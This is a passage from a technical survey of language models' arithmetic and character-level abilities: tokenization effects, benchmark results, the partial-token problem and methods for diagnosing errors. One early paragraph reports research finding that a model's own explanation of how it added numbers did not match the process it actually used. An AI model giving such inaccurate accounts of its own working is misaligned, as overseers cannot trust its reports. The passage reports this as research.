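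The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in other contexts, including tables of astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature was part of the calculation.

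When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model gave the method taught in school: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But they found no sign of that method, only the same two paths as before. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do addition by a separate process. A model's explanation of how it solved a sum is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

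### Unaided arithmetic in 2025 and 2026

Reasoning makes a large difference to arithmetic with long numbers. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave eight leading models of 2025 problems with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, many of them with decimals. The prompt forbade calculators and other tools. Here are the percentages of exactly correct answers for four of the models, using 500 problems for each operation:

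| Model | Reasoning | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 76.6 | 14.2 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | maximal | 98.4 | 97.8 | 8,749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 82.2 | 20.6 | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | maximal | 91.0 | 42.2 | 11,901 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | none | 74.6 | 20.2 | 12 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | maximal | 92.4 | 63.6 | 6,921 |
| Qwen3 235B | none | 64.4 | 18.2 | 22 |
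| Qwen3 235B | maximal | 92.0 | 64.2 | 5,789 |

GPT-5 could multiply long numbers almost perfectly, but it needed thousands of tokens, so a multiplication score for GPT-5 is meaningless without the reasoning setting. Kreitner and colleagues could not see how the closed models produced their answers, so they treat those results as upper bounds on unaided ability.

Shorter problems are much easier, and the accuracy of direct answers to them varies widely between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports accuracies on four-digit multiplication from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. These results are unsuitable as a ranking because providers run the models differently.

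Small models still struggle with even shorter numbers. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, asked five open models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters for direct answers to 16,991 multiplication problems, none harder than three digits by four. Scores ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which beat the larger Qwen3.5-2B (56.4%). Number tokenization doesn't explain the ranking, because Gemma-4-E2B uses single-digit tokens like the Qwen models but scored only 28.8%.

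Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers differed from the correct product by 1.1% on average, so a person checking them by eye could easily miss the mistake. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one (both even or both odd) in 92.7% of cases, compared with about 44% expected by chance. An error of exactly one always changes parity, so few of these errors can have been off by one. In the two highest columns, however, most errors were off by one. The parity pattern was weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent from Llama and Gemma, so it is not a general feature of arithmetic in language models.

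### What to vary in a test

Number length is the first thing to consider, but counting digits can mislead in multiplication. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) multiply the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits and call the result the arithmetic load. The load is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36, and 8 × 2 = 16 for 4000 × 3000. The measure is crude, since most people would find the second problem much easier, but it predicted accuracy well across models from several developers. Accuracy was often near zero above a load of 100, which is the load of two five-digit numbers without zeros.

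Very short problems mostly test recall. Two-digit numbers form only 8,100 ordered pairs, and many of these multiplication problems may have appeared in a model's training data. Seven-digit numbers form about 81 trillion ordered pairs, so a random pair is almost certainly new.

The number of carries in a problem and their position can affect accuracy differently, so they need separate treatment. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5's accuracy at addition hardly depended on how many carries a problem had. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that newer models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, make most of their errors in long additions where a small change in the lower digits would change whether a carry arrives. For example, 2345 + 1654 = 3999, but 2345 + 1655 = 4000. The first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the numbers being added, so a model that writes from left to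 right has to work out the carry before it writes anything else. In multiplication, Bolton and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of columns with a carry rose.

A set of seven-digit additions might include equal numbers of these types:

| Problem | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2314052 + 5423716 | 7737768 | No carries |
| 2748365 + 3175829 | 5924194 | Several separate carries |
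| 2345678 + 4654321 | 6999999 | A carry that almost happens |
| 2345678 + 4654322 | 7000000 | A carry through every column but the first |
| 8302080 + 3529456 | 11831536 | An answer longer than both numbers |

Each problem should appear in several formats, at least with and without commas. If the tokenizer groups digits from the left and commas help mainly when the answer gains a digit, grouping is the likely cause. If commas help a model that already has a token for each digit, something other than grouping must explain the improvement. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some models did as well or better with correctly placed commas, but that Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse with formatted numbers. When problems are presented as pictures or speech, the test should also check that the model has read the numbers correctly. Balter and colleagues found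 that models could read numbers correctly more than 99% of the time and still fail to multiply them.

Arithmetic tests should use at least two reasoning budgets, one as close to a direct answer as the model allows and one generous. As in spelling tests, a setting's label isn't enough to show how much the model reasons before answering. GPT-5's minimal setting used about 21 tokens per multiplication, little more than the answer itself, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's used about 100, which leaves room for some working.

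Measuring a model's unaided arithmetic requires withholding tools, not just forbidding them in the prompt. It is easy to verify that an open model had no tools, unless a developer has built a calculator into the network itself. A closed model's logs may not record all tool use. Running the same problems again with a code interpreter measures what the system can do with tools, and that score belongs in a separate column.

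Finally, the scoring should require the exact answer but accept it with or without commas. Recording the first wrong digit and the size of the error is also useful, because two models with the same score may fail in different ways, one by missing carries and the other by mishandling digits at a token boundary.

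## Testing exact string manipulation

Counting letters is rarely useful in itself, but many ordinary tasks depend on getting every character right, such as hiding the middle digits of a card number, aligning table columns or reading a map drawn with text symbols. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark of such work, with 1,700 items across ten tasks. Besides masking, tables and maps, it covers ciphers, biological sequences, keystroke logs, text with garbled letters, tree diagrams, boards from the game Gomoku (five in a row) and pairs of nearly identical symbol patterns.

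Each task breaks down into a few elementary operations. Here are three examples:

| Task | Example | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher with a shift of 1 | "Wetlands" becomes "Xfumboet" | Spelling, substitution |
| Masking a card number | 6214 6972 3200 9219 becomes `621469******9219` | Indexing, substitution, length |
| Reading a text map | How far across and down is it from X to O? | Counting, indexing, length |

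Indexing means locating a character, and substitution means replacing one character with another. Token length matters because a model has to track how many characters each token covers to keep its place. For example, masking a card number from the seventh digit on requires counting the digits in the earlier tokens. In a text map, one token may cover a symbol and several of the spaces beside it.

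Hou and colleagues deliberately kept the reasoning in SubTokenTest easy. To write the complement of a DNA sequence, a model only has to swap A with T and C with G, and the prompt gives the pairing rules. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the researchers only ask questions such as where the box is. A model can lose a full game because it plans badly or because it misreads the map, but a wrong answer to one of these questions is more likely to come from misreading the characters.

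Other kinds of error are still possible. GPT-4 correctly named the symbol at a given position on a Sokoban map 92% of the time, but correctly described the neighbouring squares only 8% of the time. If its only problem were an independent 8% chance of misreading each square, it would be right about half the time even with eight neighbours to describe. Each figure seems to rest on only about 25 questions, but the gap is too big to be chance. The model must also have had trouble with something else, such as working out which squares were neighbours or giving the answer in the required form.

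### Accuracy and reasoning tokens

This table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, with the average number of tokens the model wrote per item in brackets. For tables, the percentage is the share with perfect alignment.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | o4-mini, low budget | o4-mini, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sequences | 32 (55) | 97 (2,358) | 86 (1,447) | 98 (3,768) |
| Ciphers | 25 (554) | 40 (10,103) | 14 (3,404) | 38 (24,118) |
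| Masking | 59 (239) | 98 (2,579) | 86 (895) | 88 (3,563) |
| Aligned tables | 21 (418) | 36 (9,981) | 34 (2,436) | 59 (23,276) |
| Sokoban maps | 48 (44) | 98 (891) | 74 (1,076) | 89 (1,423) |
| Garbled letters | 79 (328) | 91 (7,694) | 20 (619) | 47 (3,325) |

On biological sequences, GPT-4 used only 55 tokens, so it can have written little more than the answer. GPT-5 used over 40 times as many and made far fewer mistakes, but the two models differ in much more than how long they reason. The two o4-mini columns better show what reasoning adds, because they compare the same model at different reasoning budgets. On ciphers, the high budget raised accuracy from 14% to 38% and used seven times as many tokens. Accuracy improved most on spotting diagonal lines on Gomoku boards, from 42% to 97%. On masking, the high budget used about four times as many tokens but raised accuracy by only two percentage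 points, which could be chance.

Exact scoring makes the cipher results look worse than they are, because a single wrong letter makes a whole passage count as wrong. A model that got 99.5% of letters right would produce a perfect 200-letter text only 37% of the time. GPT-5 got 40% of the cipher items exactly right, but its answers were on average 96% similar to the correct text. Both the exact-match rate and the average similarity are worth reporting.

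GPT-4 did much better than o4-mini at restoring text in which look-alike symbols had replaced some letters, probably because a model that recognizes the sentence can fill in the words without working through the characters. Filling in words this way also causes errors in decryption, where *CipherBank* (2025) found that models sometimes wrote a fluent phrase instead of the exact one. A test of character handling therefore needs strings that the model can't guess from context.

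Newer open models still do poorly on some string tasks, such as computing edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. When Larni and colleagues gave models four worked examples, GPT-OSS-20B scored 89% and no other model scored above 43%. Reasoning didn't help Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 30% with it and 33% without. Computing edit distance also requires comparing many ways of lining up two strings, so a model can fail even if it identifies every letter correctly.

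### Spelling a string out

Reasoning helps with string tasks largely because it lets a model spell out the string one letter at a time. The sequence GTAGTCGTGT may arrive as a few tokens of several letters each. Once the model has written the letters separately, each has its own token that the model can refer back to, and the task becomes a series of one-letter substitutions. Hou and colleagues saw the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 do this with Gomoku boards, splitting each row into single squares before looking for lines. This works only if the model spells the string correctly, because every later step relies on that copy.

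Models don't always spell a string out when they should. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded a Caesar cipher correctly by writing down the replacement for every letter. When asked to encode a message, it skipped this step and answered "muut jkkjy hxotm puze". Undoing the shift of 6 gives "goon deeds bring joty", which has a wrong letter in the first word and an extra letter in the last.

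Spelling out a string uses many tokens. A token in an English word holds about three letters on average, so giving each letter its own token roughly triples the length. Models then tend to write a sentence about each letter, put the answer together and check it, often more than once. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 13,801 tokens on Gomoku boards of 225 squares, or about 61 tokens per square.

If a model runs out of reasoning tokens, it has to guess the rest of the answer. Hou and colleagues gave a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output a sequence of 20 DNA letters and 256 tokens for reasoning. It wrote a sentence or two about each letter and was still on the third when the tokens ran out. Its answer had nine of the 20 letters right.

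### Why accuracy can fall with longer reasoning

That example comes from an experiment in which Hou and colleagues fixed the length of the model's reasoning. If the model tried to stop early, they inserted the word "Wait" to keep it going, and if it reached the set length, they cut it off. The similarity between its answers and the correct sequences rose as the length grew from 256 to 512 tokens, levelled off between 1,024 and 2,048, and then fell significantly.

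*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same rise and fall in many other studies. It also notes that wrong answers often follow longer reasoning than right ones, but this could be because models reason for longer about harder problems. Hou and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the length themselves, but they forced a 7-billion-parameter model to continue when it would have stopped. A stronger model that chooses when to stop may not lose accuracy this way.

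One of their examples shows how extra checking can ruin a correct answer. With a budget of 8,192 tokens, the model worked out the correct complement of a 20-letter RNA sequence. It then rechecked the answer, copied the original sequence incorrectly and worked from the bad copy. Its final answer was wrong, with 24 letters instead of 20.

Errors also build up over many steps. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a model completes 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time, but 100 steps only 37%. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied puzzles that require a model to track an exact arrangement of items. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% on puzzles that needed at least 10 moves to 34% on those that needed 30. They argue that the chance of error at each step also grows as the reasoning gets longer, but they estimate that this speeds up the decline only modestly.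 This accumulation explains why long strings are harder. For a string of fixed length, extra reasoning is mostly rechecking, which lowers accuracy only if the model changes right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrects wrong ones.

Spelling out a string is especially unreliable when characters repeat. In one of the Gomoku examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to read a row of 15 letters with three consecutive W's. It kept writing four W's, counted 16 letters and flagged a possible typo in the prompt. It eventually dropped the final letter to make the row fit, then wrongly concluded that no one had won.

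### Prompts that end inside a token

A model can also fail to continue a string because of where the prompt stops, which is called the partial token problem. The tokenizer splits the prompt before the model writes anything, so the end of the prompt always becomes a token boundary. If a token would normally span that point, the model receives a sequence unlike those it saw in training.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt ending in "natural language processin". The obvious next letter is g, but Llama 3.2 1B gave it a probability of only 0.002. Its tokenizer encodes "processing", with the space before it, as a single token, but splits the unfinished word into process + in. These two tokens were never followed by g in the training data, because the tokenizer would have used the whole-word token instead. The split therefore lowers the probability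 that the model gives to g.

To measure the effect, they asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and supplied the beginning of the repetition. In one condition this beginning stopped at a natural boundary that fell inside a token, such as the end of a Chinese word or a bracket in a line of code. In the other, it stopped at the previous token boundary. These are the percentages of correct continuations for Qwen3-32B:

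| Text | Prompt ends inside a token | Prompt ends at a token boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15.4 | 93.9 |
| German | 16.4 | 89.5 |
| Code | 5.1 | 88.5 |

Accuracy dropped by 61 to 96 percentage points across all the models Xu and colleagues tested. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the researchers suggest this is because larger models have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly.

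A prompt can end partway through a token when a test has the model continue raw text, complete code or finish an answer that the evaluator started. Even a space left after "Answer:" can cause this problem, because the space usually belongs to the next word's token. Ordinary chat mostly avoids it because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply, and English prompts that end with a complete word are usually safe too.

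The easiest precaution is to end the prompt at a token boundary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes a more general method that accounts for every valid token sequence that could cover the prompt, including those whose last token runs past its end. With this method, Qwen3-32B continued all three kinds of text correctly 100% of the time, and each prompt required about one extra run of the network.

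### Telling a reading error from a reasoning error

A wrong answer often doesn't reveal what went wrong. In one masking item, GPT-4 had to keep the first six and last two digits of identity numbers, but the first six and last four of card numbers. It masked five identity numbers incorrectly, which Hou and colleagues attributed to tokenization. In three of the five, however, it kept the correct last four digits, as the card rule requires, so it may have read the number properly and applied the wrong rule. In the other two, the final digits it kept were wrong, which looks more like a reading or copying error.

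An evaluator can separate these possibilities by asking for the string back, then for the operation, and then for both:

| Step | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| String | Write GTAGTCGTGT with a space between the letters. | G T A G T C G T G T |
| Operation | Write the complement of G T A G T C G T G T, keeping the spaces. | C A T C A G C A C A |
| Both | Write the complement of GTAGTCGTGT. | CATCAGCACA |

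The spaces in the first answer are essential. A model can repeat GTAGTCGTGT by copying its tokens without using any information about the letters inside them. Each step should be a separate conversation, or the model could reuse the spelling from an earlier answer. The reasoning budget should be the same throughout, and tools should be unavailable, because a line of code would do the whole task (the same issue arises with biology benchmarks). Since any single answer can be wrong by chance, the evaluator needs many strings and preferably several attempts at each. The patterns to look for are these:

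| String | Operation | Both | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Reading the string |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Carrying out the operation |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Combining the steps, or writing the result without spaces |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Unclear, so try shorter strings |

If a model gets only the combined task wrong, the evaluator can next ask for that answer with spaces between the letters too, because joining letters into ordinary text is a separate skill. In *Byte Language Models*, token-based models correctly rebuilt only 60 to 82% of ordinary words from their separated letters, while byte-level models rebuilt all of them. If spaces don't help, the evaluator can tell the model to spell the string out first. An improvement would suggest that the model had the necessary abilities but didn't use them together.

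Rabe and colleagues added spelling information to the vectors that represent a model's tokens. This raised the model's accuracy at finding the letter in a given position by 5.9 percentage points, but its accuracy at writing words backwards stayed at zero. It typically wrote the word forwards instead, so it could evidently produce the letters but failed at the operation of reversing them.

Another way to test the operation is to replace the letters with something easier to read. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode seven-letter words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Working letter by letter, it averaged 32% accuracy over the 25 possible shifts. When they gave it the same problem as a sequence of numbers, it was almost perfect, so it could do the arithmetic.

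Besides removing the letters, the number version removed the need to know the order of the alphabet and the bias toward writing familiar words, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't read the letters. That bias mattered a great deal, since GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the correct answer was as text. Prabhakar and colleagues also chose models that rarely made errors in copying letters from the prompt.

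*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar separation for visual puzzles. It compared models that solved puzzles in one step with models that first described the picture and then reasoned from the description. On the Mini-ARC puzzles, misperceiving the picture accounted for 86.4% of errors in the one-step version and 59.5% in the two-step version. Splitting up a task can change how often a model misreads it, so the combined task needs its own score.

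Asking for the string back also has a weakness, because even the strongest models make mistakes when copying repetitive text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made up of two different symbols. The strings were at least 128 symbols long and chosen to contain many repeats. All three models failed on a substantial fraction of them, and accuracy on the longer strings often fell well below 50%. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that leading models copied random letters almost flawlessly but often stopped too early or continued too long when a letter was repeated many times.

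Both papers give the same likely explanation, that a model keeps its place by matching what it has just written to the same passage in the original. In a repetitive string, many passages match, so the model can lose its place. Failure to return such a string is therefore poor evidence that the model couldn't read it. Short strings without long repeats are best for this step. Maps and game boards are full of repeats, so it is safer to ask for one numbered row at a time.

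## Checking whether tokenization causes a failure

Researchers disagree about why language models make mistakes with letters. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, blame tokenization because it cuts the connection between words and their letters. Fu and colleagues think the main problem is counting. A third explanation is that training text rarely mentions the letters in words, so models get little practice with them. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, reject both tokenization and lack of practice as explanations. They think models already have the abilities they need but fail because they answer without reasoning first.

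These explanations can all be partly true, so it is more useful to ask how much accuracy would change if the model received the letters and everything else stayed the same. Correlations can't measure this. Uzan and Pinter found that models were worse at locating letters in longer tokens, but the words also differed in other ways.

Experiments come closer to showing whether tokenization causes a failure. An evaluator can separate the letters in the prompt, train a model on letters without changing its tokenizer, compare otherwise matching models with different tokenizers, or replace the tokens with bytes. The later methods give stronger evidence but cost much more.

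### Separating the letters

The cheapest test is to put separators between the letters so that the tokenizer can't merge them. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, did this with random strings of a's and b's. They wrote each string in four formats and asked GPT-4o mini to count one of the letters, with tools switched off. The model either answered directly or followed instructions to write down a running count as it went through the string. These are the percentages of correct answers for counting a's:

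| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, reasoning | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `abba` | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| `a b b a` | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| `a, b, b, a` | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| `"a", "b", "b", "a"` | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

In the plain format, most tokens contain two to four letters. Spaces or commas separate the letters, but the tokenizer often merges a letter with the separator next to it. Only the quotation marks reliably give each letter its own token.

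Both tokenization and counting limited this model. For long strings, its direct answers in every format were not far above the 3–4% accuracy expected from guessing, so separating the letters wasn't enough. Zhang, Cao and You attribute this to the network's fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it answers. Writing a running count removes that limit. But reasoning helped with long strings only when the letters were separated. On long plain strings, all the model's errors in counting a's were undercounts, as expected if it missed some of the letters inside its tokens.

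Accuracy also depended on which letter the model counted. With reasoning and quotation marks, the model counted b's correctly in 70.8% of long strings, compared with 56.1% for a's. It was also better at counting z's than e's. Each letter had its own token in this format, so the difference can't come from tokens hiding the letters. The researchers suspect that common letters are harder to pick out because their vectors carry more information from other uses, such as "a" as a word.

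Xu and Ma tested another proposed limit on counting, the size of a model's vectors. Yehudai and colleagues had argued mathematically that a model's ability to count letters depends on this size, and that words with many different letters should be harder. Xu and Ma varied the number of different letters and word length separately. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3 had no clear connection with the number of different letters, but it fell noticeably once words reached about ten letters.

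They also separated letters, but got the opposite result from Zhang, Cao and You. They gave nine models questions about 500 English words and put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. No separator helped all the models. They then overrode the tokenizer to split the word into single-letter tokens, leaving the rest of the question the same. Accuracy was similar or worse, and they concluded that tokenization was not the cause.

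The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Zhang, Cao and You got their largest gains when they dictated the reasoning, whereas Xu and Ma let the models answer freely in up to 128 tokens. Xu and Ma also used mostly small open models, and their questions required much less counting. The average correct answer was 1.22 and the lowest was 1, so a model that always answered 1 would have scored at least about 78%. Only GPT-4o, with 82.4%, scored above that figure. The other eight models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%, so many of their mistakes were on words that contain the letter only once. Llama 3, for example, answered that "confusable" has two a's. Separators that help a model keep track of fifteen a's may do little to prevent this kind of mistake.

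Because separators change neither the model nor the letters, an improvement shows that the model can count the letters more accurately when it doesn't have to extract them from longer tokens. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because separators also make the input longer and more unusual. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the a's correctly in 50.6% of long plain strings, 91.4% of those with commas and 87.3% of those with quotation marks. Zhang, Cao and You suspect that the quotation marks did slightly worse because they made the reasoning too long. Forcing single-letter tokens has a similar drawback, since ordinary words rarely appear in that form during training.

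A good control adds separators without separating all the letters. In the comma experiment with long numbers, Singh and Strouse put the separators in places that didn't improve the grouping. For words, an evaluator can compare "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" with "str-aw-berry", which has hyphens but keeps most of the letters grouped. If both versions help equally, the benefit comes from something other than separating the letters.

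The evaluator should also try several wordings of the question. Across the six wordings that Xu and Ma tried, Llama 3's accuracy at counting letters ranged from 22.4% to 55.4%, and GPT-4o's ranged from 82.4% to 93.4%. An evaluator who uses only one wording could easily mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of tokenization.

### Training a model on letters

If a model learns to count letters without any change to its tokenizer, tokenization can't have made the task impossible. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. They used 7,790 words labelled with the number of r's, then tested it on another 7,790 words. They repeated the experiment with a's and m's. These are the percentages of wrong answers:

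| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated errors on the letter used in training. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learns how many r's each token contains. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on r's also reduced errors on m's from 11.77% to 1.60%, even though the training examples contained no information about m's. GPT-4o probably already had usable information about m's and learned to apply it. It is unclear why training on r's or m's barely changed the error rate on a's.

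Fine-tuning a model on one letter task can improve its score on that task without making it better with letters in general. When Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on 10,000 examples of letter counting with written reasoning, its accuracy on that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy at counting the different letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%, and at counting all the letters from 74.6% to 64.4%.

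A model that received the letters might not have needed the extra training, so these experiments don't show that tokenization is harmless. They also don't settle whether the original models lacked practice. Xu and Ma tested this by giving models film reviews and tweets written out letter by letter. The models still identified the sentiment far more often than chance, and only slightly less often than with ordinary text. Xu and Ma take this as evidence that the models didn't lack character-level training. But a model could be good at putting letters together into words, which identifying sentiment requires, and still be bad at taking words apart, which counting letters requires.

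Another approach is to vary the segmentation more during training. *StochasTok* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly picks a token at random and, where possible, replaces it with two shorter tokens that spell the same text. The same word then appears in many splits, as in Kaushal and Mahowald's small experiment with word vectors. All the pieces come from the existing vocabulary, so the developer can use the method during or after the original training and then return to ordinary segmentation.

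If a model improves after this kind of training, it is probably because it has learned more about what its tokens contain. It still doesn't receive the letters themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* makes this objection to random splitting in general. The commenter expects such models to know more about their tokens but still have trouble with tasks that would be trivial if they could attend to each letter directly.

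Rabe and colleagues' spelling bee embeddings come closer to supplying the letters. An embedding is the vector that represents a token when it enters the network. The method averages the usual vector with one built from the token's first 16 bytes and their positions. The tokenizer and the number of tokens stay the same. For each model size, from about 40 million to 800 million parameters, Rabe and colleagues trained a standard model and a modified one on the same text in the same order.

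In the largest models, the added spelling information raised accuracy at counting a letter from 12.6% to 27.4%. Nearly everything else was the same, so this is good evidence that tokenization hiding the letters was part of the problem. However, the modified models still got almost three-quarters of the counting questions wrong, because having the spelling in its input doesn't teach a model how to use it.

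These models were small and had relatively little training, so a large model that has already learned most spellings might gain less. Rabe and colleagues checked this only for general language modelling. When they trained a model of about 100 million parameters on ten times as much text, spelling bee embeddings still improved its predictions by almost as much as before (loss fell by 0.021 instead of 0.025). They didn't report whether the advantage at counting letters also lasted.

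### Changing the tokenizer

Comparing two existing models with different tokenizers reveals little about the effect of tokenization, because the models usually also differ in size, design and training data. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. Each has about a billion parameters, not counting its token vectors, and was trained on roughly 100 billion tokens from the same collection of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. The tokenizers include those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and ByT5, whose tokens are bytes. If two vocabularies share a token, its vector started with the same value in both models.

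The researchers tested how well the models coped with altered text. They began with easy multiple-choice questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", which most of the models answered correctly. They then introduced spelling mistakes, missing accents, look-alike characters, unusual formatting and other changes that leave the meaning intact but alter the tokens. They measured robustness by the share of its original accuracy that a model lost. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, counts as a loss of 0.25. These are the results for six of the tokenizers, along with the average for all 14:

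| Tokenizer | English spelling and grammar errors | Typos and other noise in English | Styled Unicode characters | Average over all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
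| Average of all 14 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

TokenMonster was the most robust overall, although it has only 32,000 tokens and its developer built the vocabulary from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because it represents the same word more consistently, for instance by treating "hello" the same with and without a space in front. However, the model trained with it was less accurate than others on the unaltered questions.

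XGLM lost far less accuracy on styled characters because its tokenizer converts them to ordinary ones before splitting the text. This is the biggest difference in the table, and it doesn't depend on where tokens begin and end. When a model fails on unusual characters, an evaluator should therefore check for this conversion as well as checking the segmentation.

To test the effect of scale, the researchers trained models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, all using Llama 3.2's tokenizer. The models' average losses were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. The researchers conclude that robustness depends mainly on the tokenizer and hardly on scale. The evidence supports the claim about tokenizers well, but the claim about scale is a little too strong. Going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters reduced the average loss by 0.04, which is almost as much as the gap between the best and worst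 tokenizers other than TokenMonster (0.22 to 0.27). Much larger commercial-scale models were only modestly more robust, which supports the claim that scale alone doesn't solve the problem.

Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, but the amount of text differed. With ByT5's tokenizer, 100 billion tokens is about 100 gigabytes of text, while with Gemma 2's it is 471 gigabytes. The researchers also trained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text affected accuracy on the original questions but didn't explain the differences in robustness.

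TokSuite shows that tokenizers affect a model's behaviour, but it doesn't test spelling or letter counting. Cosma and colleagues came closer to these skills in a controlled experiment that trained small models, of about 10 million parameters, on 19 artificial tasks. Seven involved rearranging words and twelve involved letters, such as removing every r from a sentence or writing it backwards. None of the tasks required counting, so poor counting can't explain the results.

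Each word in this experiment was a random string of letters with its own token. If a task changed the letters in a word, the model had to write the result in single-letter tokens. To reverse a word, for example, it had to learn which letters the word's token stood for. The researchers varied word length and vocabulary size (from 256 to about 33,000 tokens) and tracked accuracy over 750,000 training steps.

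The models showed almost no ability on the letter tasks for much of their training, then improved abruptly. The improvement came later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens, which makes sense if a model has to learn each token's spelling separately. Cosma and colleagues compare learning these spellings to learning common-sense facts that people seldom write down. They explain the sudden improvement with percolation theory, which describes how links in a network, here between tokens and letters, can join into one large cluster once there are enough of them.

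Scoring only perfect answers can make gradual progress look sudden, because a model gets no credit until every letter is right. The researchers defend their scoring by pointing to earlier work in which softer measures changed at the same point in training. Strict scoring also doesn't explain why a larger vocabulary delays the improvement.

They also added a small component that gives the model information about the letters in each token. With this component, models learned the letter tasks early, and vocabulary size made practically no difference. This is strong evidence that tokenization caused the delay in these models. It also suggests that a standard model can overcome the difficulty with enough training, which fits the improvement in spelling from older models to newer ones. A large model trained on real text may need a very different amount of training.

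### Replacing tokens with bytes

The most direct test is to remove the tokenizer. Training a competitive byte-level model from scratch is expensive, and the result would differ from existing models in many other ways. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) instead converted a trained token-based model into one that reads and writes bytes. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a university news item, reports that *Nature* published the method in 2026 as *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes*.

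Bolmo 7B is a conversion of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It keeps Olmo's main network and puts new, smaller networks around it. Text passes through the model like this:

1. A small network reads the bytes one at a time and produces a vector for each.
2. Another component groups the bytes into patches, which at first closely match Olmo's tokens. It looks one byte ahead to decide where a patch ends. After "Wor", for example, the right choice depends on whether the next letter is an l, as in "World".
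3. The main network processes one vector per patch, which saves computation.
4. A final small network combines the result with the information about individual bytes and writes the next bytes one by one.

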